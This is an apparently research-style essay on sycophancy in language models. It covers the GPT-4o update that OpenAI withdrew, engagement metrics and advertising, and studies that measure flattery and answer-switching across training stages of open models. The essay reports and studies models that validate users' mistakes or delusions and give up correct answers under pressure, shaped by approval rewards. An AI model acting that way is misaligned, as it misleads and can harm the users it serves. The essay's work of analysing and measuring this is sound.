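If these staff members are right, GPT-4o had been trained on users' comparisons all along, and HH increased the amount. Each comparison is a choice between two replies, which is the input the Bradley-Terry formula takes, so the data needs no conversion before training. Unlike paid annotators, the users making these choices are the people the model may be flattering. The account of LUPO depends on unnamed staff, but it is compatible with OpenAI's first statement, which describes user signals as a regular part of how the company shapes its models.

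OpenAI could probably settle much of this, because its engineers built many candidates for the April update from slightly different recipes. Comparing sycophancy in candidates that differed only in the thumbs reward would directly estimate $\Delta$, the effect of the engagement-shaped ingredient, in a frontier model.

### What the next models kept

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back on delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. On the survival condition, this evidence suggests that OpenAI could suppress much of the habit when it tried to.

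Many users disliked GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reports complaints that it was colder and more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend, and Altman restored access to GPT-4o. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo quoted by Schechner and colleagues, he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now have the benefits.

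When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took account of users who had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", according to Fortune (2026). Users of those models can choose a base tone, such as "friendly", and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm.

This suggests that a model's disposition can pass to a later model through users' preferences, without shared weights, data or a reward model. People who had grown attached to one model asked for its manner in the next, and the company obliged. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues worried that a recommender might shift its users' tastes toward whatever produces engagement. Those tastes could outlast the system and influence the design of its successors. The case is only suggestive, because some of these users may have wanted a warm assistant before they used GPT-4o.

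The case also concerns warmth rather than sycophancy. Somebody who selects "friendly" has requested the tone, so it no longer counts as a persuasive disposition, but they haven't asked the model to agree with their mistakes. A researcher could test whether agreement returned along with warmth by giving GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 the same false claims at each tone setting. If the friendly setting produced more agreement, users would be getting sycophancy they had not chosen.

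### Whether former Meta staff brought the metrics

One explanation, based on team culture, is that staff who join an AI company from businesses that depend on attention bring the measures they know, such as daily active users. On this account, the company uses those measures to choose which candidate model to launch, and the chosen model's behavior survives.

The last step is sound, and it can have a large effect without anyone training on engagement. Suppose managers choose the best of five candidates by return rate, which correlates at 0.5 with sycophancy. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chosen model will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on return rate and $0.5 \times 1.16 = 0.58$ above it on sycophancy. If each release builds on the last and the candidates keep varying as much, five launches will raise sycophancy by an average of 2.9 standard deviations.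 Meta's proposed release gate, which uses predicted heart reactions, would work in much the same way. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, though the HH case suggests that the true figure is above zero.

The evidence about staff is much thinner. In an article on OpenAI's "Facebook era", The Information counted about 630 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their current employer and had worked for Meta, or around 20% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees. One employee said the company's Slack had a channel just for former Meta employees.

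The number of former Meta employees at OpenAI doesn't show how much influence they have. Meta also trains language models and runs huge data centers, so some of them may never have worked on feeds or advertising. The count includes everyone from recruiters to researchers, but only a few people decide what to launch. It lacks a baseline, since other large technology companies may employ a similar share of people from Meta. Meta has also hired many people from OpenAI, which makes the count harder to interpret. The share of former feed and advertising managers among those who approve launches would be more informative, especially if it had changed before the launches did.

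The known timing doesn't favor the theory. Fidji Simo, who had spent a decade at Meta and risen to run Facebook, became OpenAI's chief executive of applications in the summer of 2025, after the company had released and withdrawn HH. GPT-5, the less validating model, came out that summer.

Turley, who oversaw the April update, had worked at the file-storage service Dropbox and the grocery-delivery service Instacart. His product team made usage figures important at OpenAI. In early 2023, Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," Turley said, because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used their work. Return rates are a standard measure for consumer software, so OpenAI could have adopted them without hiring anyone from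 social media. This weakens the argument about Meta but not a broader version of it, in which the relevant change was from a research laboratory to a consumer business.

Simo addressed the worry at a first all-hands meeting. Two employees told The Information that Simo expressed no interest in repeating the Meta years and said OpenAI should do things differently. Not everyone present was reassured. The statement is evidence of Simo's intentions, but only later launches can show whether OpenAI acted on them.

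OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. They often are, but a return visit also counts as a success when the user is lonely or dependent. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish which came first, as unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

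The company also did not have a single culture. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI staff argued over whether the companion app Replika should be allowed to use its models. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, thought it too risky, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Model Behavior's objection to HH continued this tradition of internal caution, but the company overruled it in April 2025.

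The lack of a sycophancy test could explain the April decision about as well as company culture does. OpenAI measured how much users liked HH but not how sycophantic it was. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some experts were astounded that OpenAI had no equivalent in its release process. With such a test, the same managers might have seen that the two measures conflicted and chosen differently. One could attribute the missing test to the culture too, but then the culture theory could explain almost any mistake.

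The public also knows about HH because it failed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers' doubts have stopped a launch, or how often managers overruled the testers and the model turned out fine. A fair test of the theory would use every launch decision where the testers' judgment conflicted with the metrics.

### What the companies promise about engagement

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), signed by Simo, the company is firmer about time spent: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

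Neither commitment would have prevented HH's release. According to the employees, HH did well on preferences and daily returns, and OpenAI has not renounced either measure. Time spent and return visits can diverge, as they did in Chai's experiments. A company could therefore fully keep its promise about time spent and still select for flattery, if flattery brings people back.

Anthropic rejects both measures. Its *Claude is a space to think* commits the company to keeping advertising out of conversations with Claude. Anthropic argues that even ads shown separately from the answers would create an incentive to optimize for time spent and for how often people return, even though the most useful conversation might be short. The company could still change its policy, and promises to be open about its reasons if it does. The pledge also has commercial uses. PPC Land describes an expensive Super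 Bowl campaign in which Anthropic attacked OpenAI's decision to carry ads.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want people to return, because subscribers who stop using a product cancel. OpenAI likewise connects satisfaction with subscriptions, saying it hopes satisfied users will "subscribe for the long haul". The obvious example is HH, which OpenAI released more than nine months before ChatGPT carried any ads.

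Meta is the most open about wanting engagement, as the work on its character chatbots showed. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalize the posts and ads they see. That policy sends data from the chatbot to the recommender, which is the opposite of the direction at issue here, but it also makes long, revealing conversations more valuable to Meta.

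The public positions of Google and xAI have mostly concerned advertising. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans to put ads in its Gemini app. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI intended to sell places in Grok's answers. Neither statement covers whether users' ratings or return visits should shape training, which matters more for a model's disposition. Whether a company carries ads does not determine whether it trains on user approval.

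### After advertising came to ChatGPT

Altman had once called advertising a "last resort", as Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads for American adults on its free and cheapest plans. People on the free plan could turn the ads off if they accepted fewer daily messages.

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. In May, the company let advertisers bid by the click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By the end of August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). The number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000 in under two months (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

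OpenAI's central promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the answer and another selects the ads. In the ad system, a separate language model reads the conversation and proposes ads, further checks estimate their relevance and likely engagement, and an auction sets the placement and price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the chosen ad, which appears below the answer.

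If this separation holds, ad clicks never become a reward for the model that answers questions, so the first step, exposure, does not occur. Meta, by contrast, trained AdLlama directly on clicks. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model trained or fine-tuned to earn advertising revenue. The separation answers part of that criticism, since OpenAI says it does not train or fine-tune its models for that purpose.

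Keeping the advertising code separate doesn't keep advertising out of launch decisions, however. Suppose OpenAI tests two answering models, and users of the second have longer conversations about shopping. The second will show more ads and earn more money, although its weights have had no contact with the advertising system. If OpenAI considers revenue when choosing between them, advertising has influenced the answers. Preventing this would require a rule about which metrics the people approving a launch may consider. Search Engine Land quotes OpenAI's Asad Awan as ranking user trust above user value, advertiser value and revenue, in that order. That is the right sort of rule, but trust is harder to measure than revenue, and with the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to something it could measure than to something it couldn't.

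OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, resigned over the ads on the day the test began, Edwards (2026) reports in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig believes that building an advertising business on what people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs creates a serious risk of manipulation. She doesn't consider advertising wrong in itself, but she doubts that OpenAI will keep to its own principles as revenue grows.

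Hitzig saw the company's incentives from the inside, so the warning deserves more weight than an outsider's. But it is a prediction about what the company may do later, and it includes no evidence that ads had already changed an answer.

Other people who worked on safety or ethics also left OpenAI in 2026, but not all of them were protesting against advertising. *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the departure of the company's ethics lead and mentions those of Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety work around GPT-5, and Joshua Achiam. David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October and called the company's culture "broken". He complained that OpenAI releases products and repairs them afterward, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's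 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Robinson was writing mainly about AI agents acting without permission, but his description fits HH well. It points to a cultural cause, a willingness to let the public find the faults, that is unrelated to Facebook or engagement.

OpenAI has not moved steadily toward products that compete for users' attention since then, either. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was winding down side projects, including its video app Sora, as it tried to catch up with Anthropic, whose growth had come largely from tools for programmers.

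### Whether culture is a separate route

Staff and metrics can affect a model only through what the company does to it. They may lead the company to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, raise the weight on a reward, skip a test or release one candidate over another. If two companies used the same data, rewards and training code and released the same candidate, their models would behave identically, however different their staff. In this sense, culture helps explain why a company uses certain data and rewards, but it isn't a separate influence on the model.

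Launch selection is a partial exception because, as with Meta's proposed gate, it can change an assistant without leaving a trace in the training data or reward models. But the change still results from a decision that someone could record, along with the candidates, their scores and the reason for the choice. Such records would be far better evidence of a model's origins than where its makers used to work.

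Company culture matters most over several generations of models. GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model might share a habit because the later model learned it from GPT-4o's outputs, or because the same people applied the same metrics to both, with nothing passing between the models. These explanations look alike from outside the company, so a run of sycophantic models from one company is poor evidence that any of them inherited the trait from another.

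The remedies also differ. Filtering out the old model's replies should stop a habit that passes through data, but a habit the company keeps selecting for will come back. OpenAI removed HH within days, and by December its chief executive was asking for better use of the same kind of signal. The next model wouldn't necessarily be sycophantic, since the company had meanwhile promised sycophancy tests that could block a launch. Only its launch records could show whether the test results outweigh the number of daily users when the two conflict.

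## At which stage of training sycophancy appears

A company that tracks its daily users may release a sycophantic model that would have been just as sycophantic without that tracking. Measuring the effect of engagement optimization therefore requires knowing how sycophantic models become without it. The developers of some open models publish checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so researchers can test a model before and after the training that rewards it for pleasing people.

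### An early disagreement about pretrained models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models side with a user's stated opinions. Each prompt introduced a user, such as a researcher with firm views about their field, and asked the model to choose between two positions on a related question. Large pretrained models tended to choose the user's side, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Perez and colleagues thought the tendency might come from web text, since people on sites like Reddit often talk with others who share their views.

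*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conflicting results that followed. Wei and colleagues found the same behavior in Google's larger pretrained PaLM models, where it increased with model size. But when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of the Anthropic tests on OpenAI's models in 2023, the base models showed little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned versions clearly agreed with the user.

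These researchers tested models from different companies, trained on different text, so their findings could all be right. The Anthropic and Google models are especially useful evidence because they predate ChatGPT and can't have learned to agree by reading its replies, as more recent pretrained models could have.

### What paid raters reward

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that human raters prefer replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined this explanation using the data and reward model behind Anthropic's assistants. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply crowdworkers had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among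 the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated replies that either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 drafts, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive sycophantic replies.

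Crowdworkers showed a similar weakness. They tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some presumably chose the wrong reply because it convinced them, since the mistaken beliefs weren't their own and they couldn't look anything up.

This bias is a serious alternative to engagement as an explanation for sycophancy, but it doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant feedback toward what they liked. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, which suggests that earlier stages contribute too.

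### How a biased reward increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model agree with more false beliefs. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let $t = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimization, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For small $t$, the share of agreeing replies changes by approximately

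$$p_t - p_0 \approx t\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = t\,p_0(1-p_0)\,g$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's replies, $p_0$ is the share of them that agree, and $g$ is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of the others. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to earn more.

Suppose that 30% of the starting model's replies agree and that agreeing earns 0.5 more reward. The covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.105$, so one unit of optimization raises agreement to about 40.5%. If the reward depends only on whether a reply agrees, the exact answer is

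$$p_t = \frac{p_0\,e^{tg}}{p_0\,e^{tg} + 1 - p_0} = \frac{0.3\,e^{0.5}}{0.3\,e^{0.5} + 0.7} \approx 41.4\%$$

The approximation fails under strong optimization. With $\beta = 0.1$, or $t = 10$, it gives an impossible share of 135%, while the exact share is 98.5%.

How often a model agrees with false beliefs before optimization matters as much as the reward. If that rate starts at 1%, the same reward and one unit of optimization would raise it to only 1.6%, because there are few agreeing replies to amplify. Pretraining and fine-tuning set the starting rate, so they help determine how much damage a biased reward can do.

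The gap $g$ comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correcting reply $y_0$. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, then

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If raters chose the agreeing reply 62% of the time in every such pair, the gap would be about 0.49, close to the one in the example.

Very light training can reduce agreement even when agreeing replies win most comparisons with corrections. In an invented example, nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections, so very light training would slightly reduce it. At $t = 1$, training has nearly eliminated the fawning replies and favors the more polished agreement, which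 raises overall agreement from 30% to about 37%. A developer might see the crudest flattery disappear while the model agrees with more mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents any increase is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tr} \mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{tr} \mid A=0]}\right\}$$

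In the first example the penalty is exactly 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps the share at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the model closest to the result of ordinary preference training. But the penalty does not reduce the original 30%, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. If the detector is faulty, the model can learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy.

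They tested how often real reward models have the bias. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, consistent with the theory. However, the two sets of replies were generated with different instructions, so some of the difference in scores may reflect how encouraging or confident the replies sounded.

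These results don't show what user signals might add to paid ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer the reply that agrees with it. ChatGPT users are in this position when they choose between two replies to their own question. The conjecture is plausible but untested. A company could test it by asking strangers to compare pairs of replies its users have already judged, training one reward model on each set of choices, and measuring $g$ for both.

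### Three open models measured after every stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at sizes of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran three tests on each pretrained model and again after every major stage of later training. SycEval measures how often counterarguments make a model switch from correct to wrong answers on mathematical and medical questions. The second test is Perez and colleagues' opinion test. The third, ELEPHANT, consists mostly of requests for personal advice and measures whether the reply validates the user, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Some of its questions come from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

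The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
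| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Sycophancy rose most during fine-tuning, when ELEPHANT scores increased by 27 to 35 points over those of the pretrained models. After fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

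The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of the later stages. On the opinion test, a model with no bias toward the user would score 50, so the excess over 50 is a better measure of sycophancy. By that measure, about a third of OLMo 3's final bias appeared after fine-tuning. Most of that increase, 11.7 points, came from the last stage of reinforcement learning, which Yang and colleagues describe as training on verifiable rewards.

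Blank and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same OLMo 3 model: its sycophancy emerged during preference training. They also replaced the developers' method, DPO, with six others that learn from both good and bad examples, and each produced at least as much sycophancy. Much of the disagreement may come from the tests, because Blank and colleagues used short objections such as "Are you sure?", while SycEval also includes false justifications and citations. OLMo 3 already had a SycEval score of 60.5 after fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase.

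Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of sycophancy. They identified a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. For each model, the four datasets that produced it most strongly came from fine-tuning. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference comparisons.

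This part of the study is less convincing than the table. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of grade-school math problems, and the next highest consists of Python exercises. Neither offers much opportunity for flattery. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples often contain cheerful words and named characters, so the pattern may partly reflect those features. Strengthening the pattern inside OLMo 3 raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, well within the margin of error, although weakening it did reduce sycophancy.

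### How firmly a model holds its answer

Yao and colleagues argue that counting changed answers confuses a strong pull from the user with a weakly held answer. They measure the two separately. If a model gives its own answer the probability $p(a)$ and the answer the user suggests $p(b)$, its initial lead is

$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

and the push is the amount by which the user's suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

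Suppose that a user's comment, "I think the answer is B", raises the log-probability of B by 1 relative to the original answer in each of two models. Before the comment, the first model gave its own answer a probability of 50% and B 30%, a log-probability lead of 0.5, so it switches to B. The second gave them 90% and 5%, a lead of 2.9, so it keeps its answer. The second model looks more independent even though the user influenced both equally.

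Yao and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it, and read the answer probabilities directly. Training after pretraining typically increased the lead of a model's top answer over the others by a factor of 2 to 20, without a matching gain in accuracy. The released models therefore tended to change their answers less often than their base models when a question came with a suggestion, even though the suggestions shifted their preferences at least as much.

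The base models already gave more weight to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between suggestions, the same suggestion had the larger effect in both the base and released models. However, some of this effect is simpler than deference, since even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which is not a recommendation, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

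When the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. When the objection named another option, the models with further training switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, and OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers.

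A model that treated the objection as evidence would resist more when it was surer of its answer. Most of these models barely resisted more when they were surer, so Yao and colleagues call the behavior compliance. The behavior was already present after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

The distinction resolves part of the early disagreement, because Perez and colleagues measured whether models agreed with opinions in the prompt, while many later researchers measured whether models gave in to objections. It may also explain why Yang and colleagues' pretrained models did so badly on SycEval. A base model that gives weight to authoritative claims could well accept a false citation but keep its answer when asked only "Are you sure?"

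### Which questions a model gives in on

Similar sycophancy scores before and after a training stage don't show that the later model inherited the behavior, because the two models may give in to users on different questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, checked for this in 741 checkpoints from 30 open lineages, including 504 from pretraining.

Huang and Cai used 240 moral scenarios, including one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They supplied the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the verdict without giving a reason, or made a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the verdict changed after an opposing opinion or a challenge than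 after the neutral remark. This control matters because, at the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, the model changed the supplied verdict 46% of the time even after the neutral remark.

In most lineages, the models yielded to users before any post-training, though the behavior began at different points. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a user's opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when the developers began mixing instruction-style data into the training text. K2-Horizon yielded from its first published checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, which raised the effect from 10 to 27 points. Between the base and final models, the effect changed by 11 points in the typical lineage, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

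The particular questions on which a model yielded changed far more. Huang and Cai used each checkpoint's pattern of yielding to predict the final model's, after accounting for how the checkpoint answered without pressure. The base model's pattern reduced the remaining prediction error by a median of 3% and at most 31%. For the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, the fine-tuned checkpoint's pattern reduced it by 39–89%, and the pattern after preference training by 78–97%.

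Models trained from the same base can therefore have very different weaknesses. In the peanut scenario, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which was trained from the same base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. The main exceptions were versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Using the base model's pattern to predict theirs removed 33–94% of the error.

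Auditors who can examine only some of a model's answers could use earlier checkpoints to choose which ones. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict which fifth of the scenarios would be most sensitive to pressure. The model's own preference-trained checkpoint correctly identified 90% of those scenarios, compared with 50% for a related model from the same base and 20% for random guessing.

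Pretraining can still leave a general tendency, as it did in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, while later training changes where that tendency appears. So any influence of engagement-shaped web text on a finished assistant won't necessarily appear at the base model's weak points.

### Whether these models were free of engagement signals

The open models are a good test of the difference condition only if nobody trained them on user signals. The datasets that Yang and colleagues list for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 include no thumbs-up ratings, heart reactions or return visits. The preference data for SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 includes comparisons between answers from a large and a small Qwen model. These three models became sycophantic without a direct reward for engagement. It is unclear whether this is true of every model in the other two studies, because companies such as Meta and Mistral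 don't publish all of their assistants' training data.

None of the experiments included an engagement reward, so the finding does not rule out that one would add to sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests that such a reward would increase agreement more if earlier training had already made the model sycophantic. The factor $p_0(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the starting model's rate of agreement, is largest when the model agrees half the time. The reward that raised agreement from 1% to 1.6% would raise it from 50% to 62%.

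The training data for these models also included text shaped by engagement. SmolLM3's pretraining data includes the web corpus that Li and colleagues filtered partly by using Reddit votes. In a small check of such votes, Yang and colleagues compared about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The reply that users preferred scored higher on the team's internal measure of sycophancy in only 52–53% of pairs. If the measure can be trusted, forum votes barely favor sycophancy.

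Fine-tuning data is a more likely source of hidden influence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading commercial models generated a sizable share of it, and that those models had already gone through preference training. The distillation research showed that a student model can learn unintended things from such answers. Sycophancy that appears during one model's fine-tuning could therefore come from another model's preference training. If that other model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI reportedly trained on users' choices between replies, those choices could have indirectly influenced an open model.

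A pretrained checkpoint may also carry this influence. The late pretraining data for OLMo 3 included Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples as plain text, along with answers and reasoning from other assistants, so any sycophancy in its base model may not have come from ordinary web pages. Huang and Cai observed a rise in sycophancy when the developers added instruction-style data. This suggests that the assistant text was the source, though the developers changed other things at the same time.

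Yang and colleagues' dataset scores are weak evidence of the same thing. No Robots and OpenAssistant, two human-written datasets used to fine-tune Tülu 3, both scored below the average for the model's training data. But people also write more plainly than chatbots, which could explain the lower scores even if these datasets are no less sycophantic.

A better test would start with two copies of a pretrained model that had seen no chatbot text. Researchers could fine-tune one on replies written by people and the other on a commercial assistant's replies to the same prompts. They could then make two copies of each fine-tuned model and do preference training on one with strangers' comparisons and on the other with users' judgments of their own conversations. Comparing the four models would show how much sycophancy comes from the assistant's replies, how much comes from the users' judgments, and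 whether either strengthens the other's effect. An academic group could probably afford the fine-tuning for a model the size of SmolLM3, but it would need users willing to share their conversations.

### What short tests miss

All three studies of training stages rely on brief exchanges. Yao and colleagues use a single-letter answer given after at most two turns, and Huang and Cai use a one-word verdict. ELEPHANT is closer to ordinary use because it scores open-ended advice, including emotional validation, but it usually scores only one reply to one message.

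The worst reported effects of GPT-4o developed over hours or days. In a long conversation, the model's earlier praise remains in its context, and it may continue in the same style, while the user may present a bad idea with increasing confidence. Yao and colleagues cite research in which repeated objections, over as many as 25 turns, changed more answers than a single objection did.

A small change in a one-reply test can also matter more over a long conversation. Suppose preference training raises the chance of endorsing a user's bad plan from 2% to 5% per reply. If replies were independent, the chance of at least one endorsement in fifty replies would rise from 64% to 92%. Real replies aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but the assumed increase of three points is smaller than the average increase of 4.2 points that led Yang and colleagues to give preference training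 a secondary role.

None of the tests covers unrequested praise, engagement hooks or chatbots that present themselves as companions. Ordinary fine-tuning may explain much of a model's readiness to agree without explaining these habits, which are more closely tied to keeping people in the conversation.
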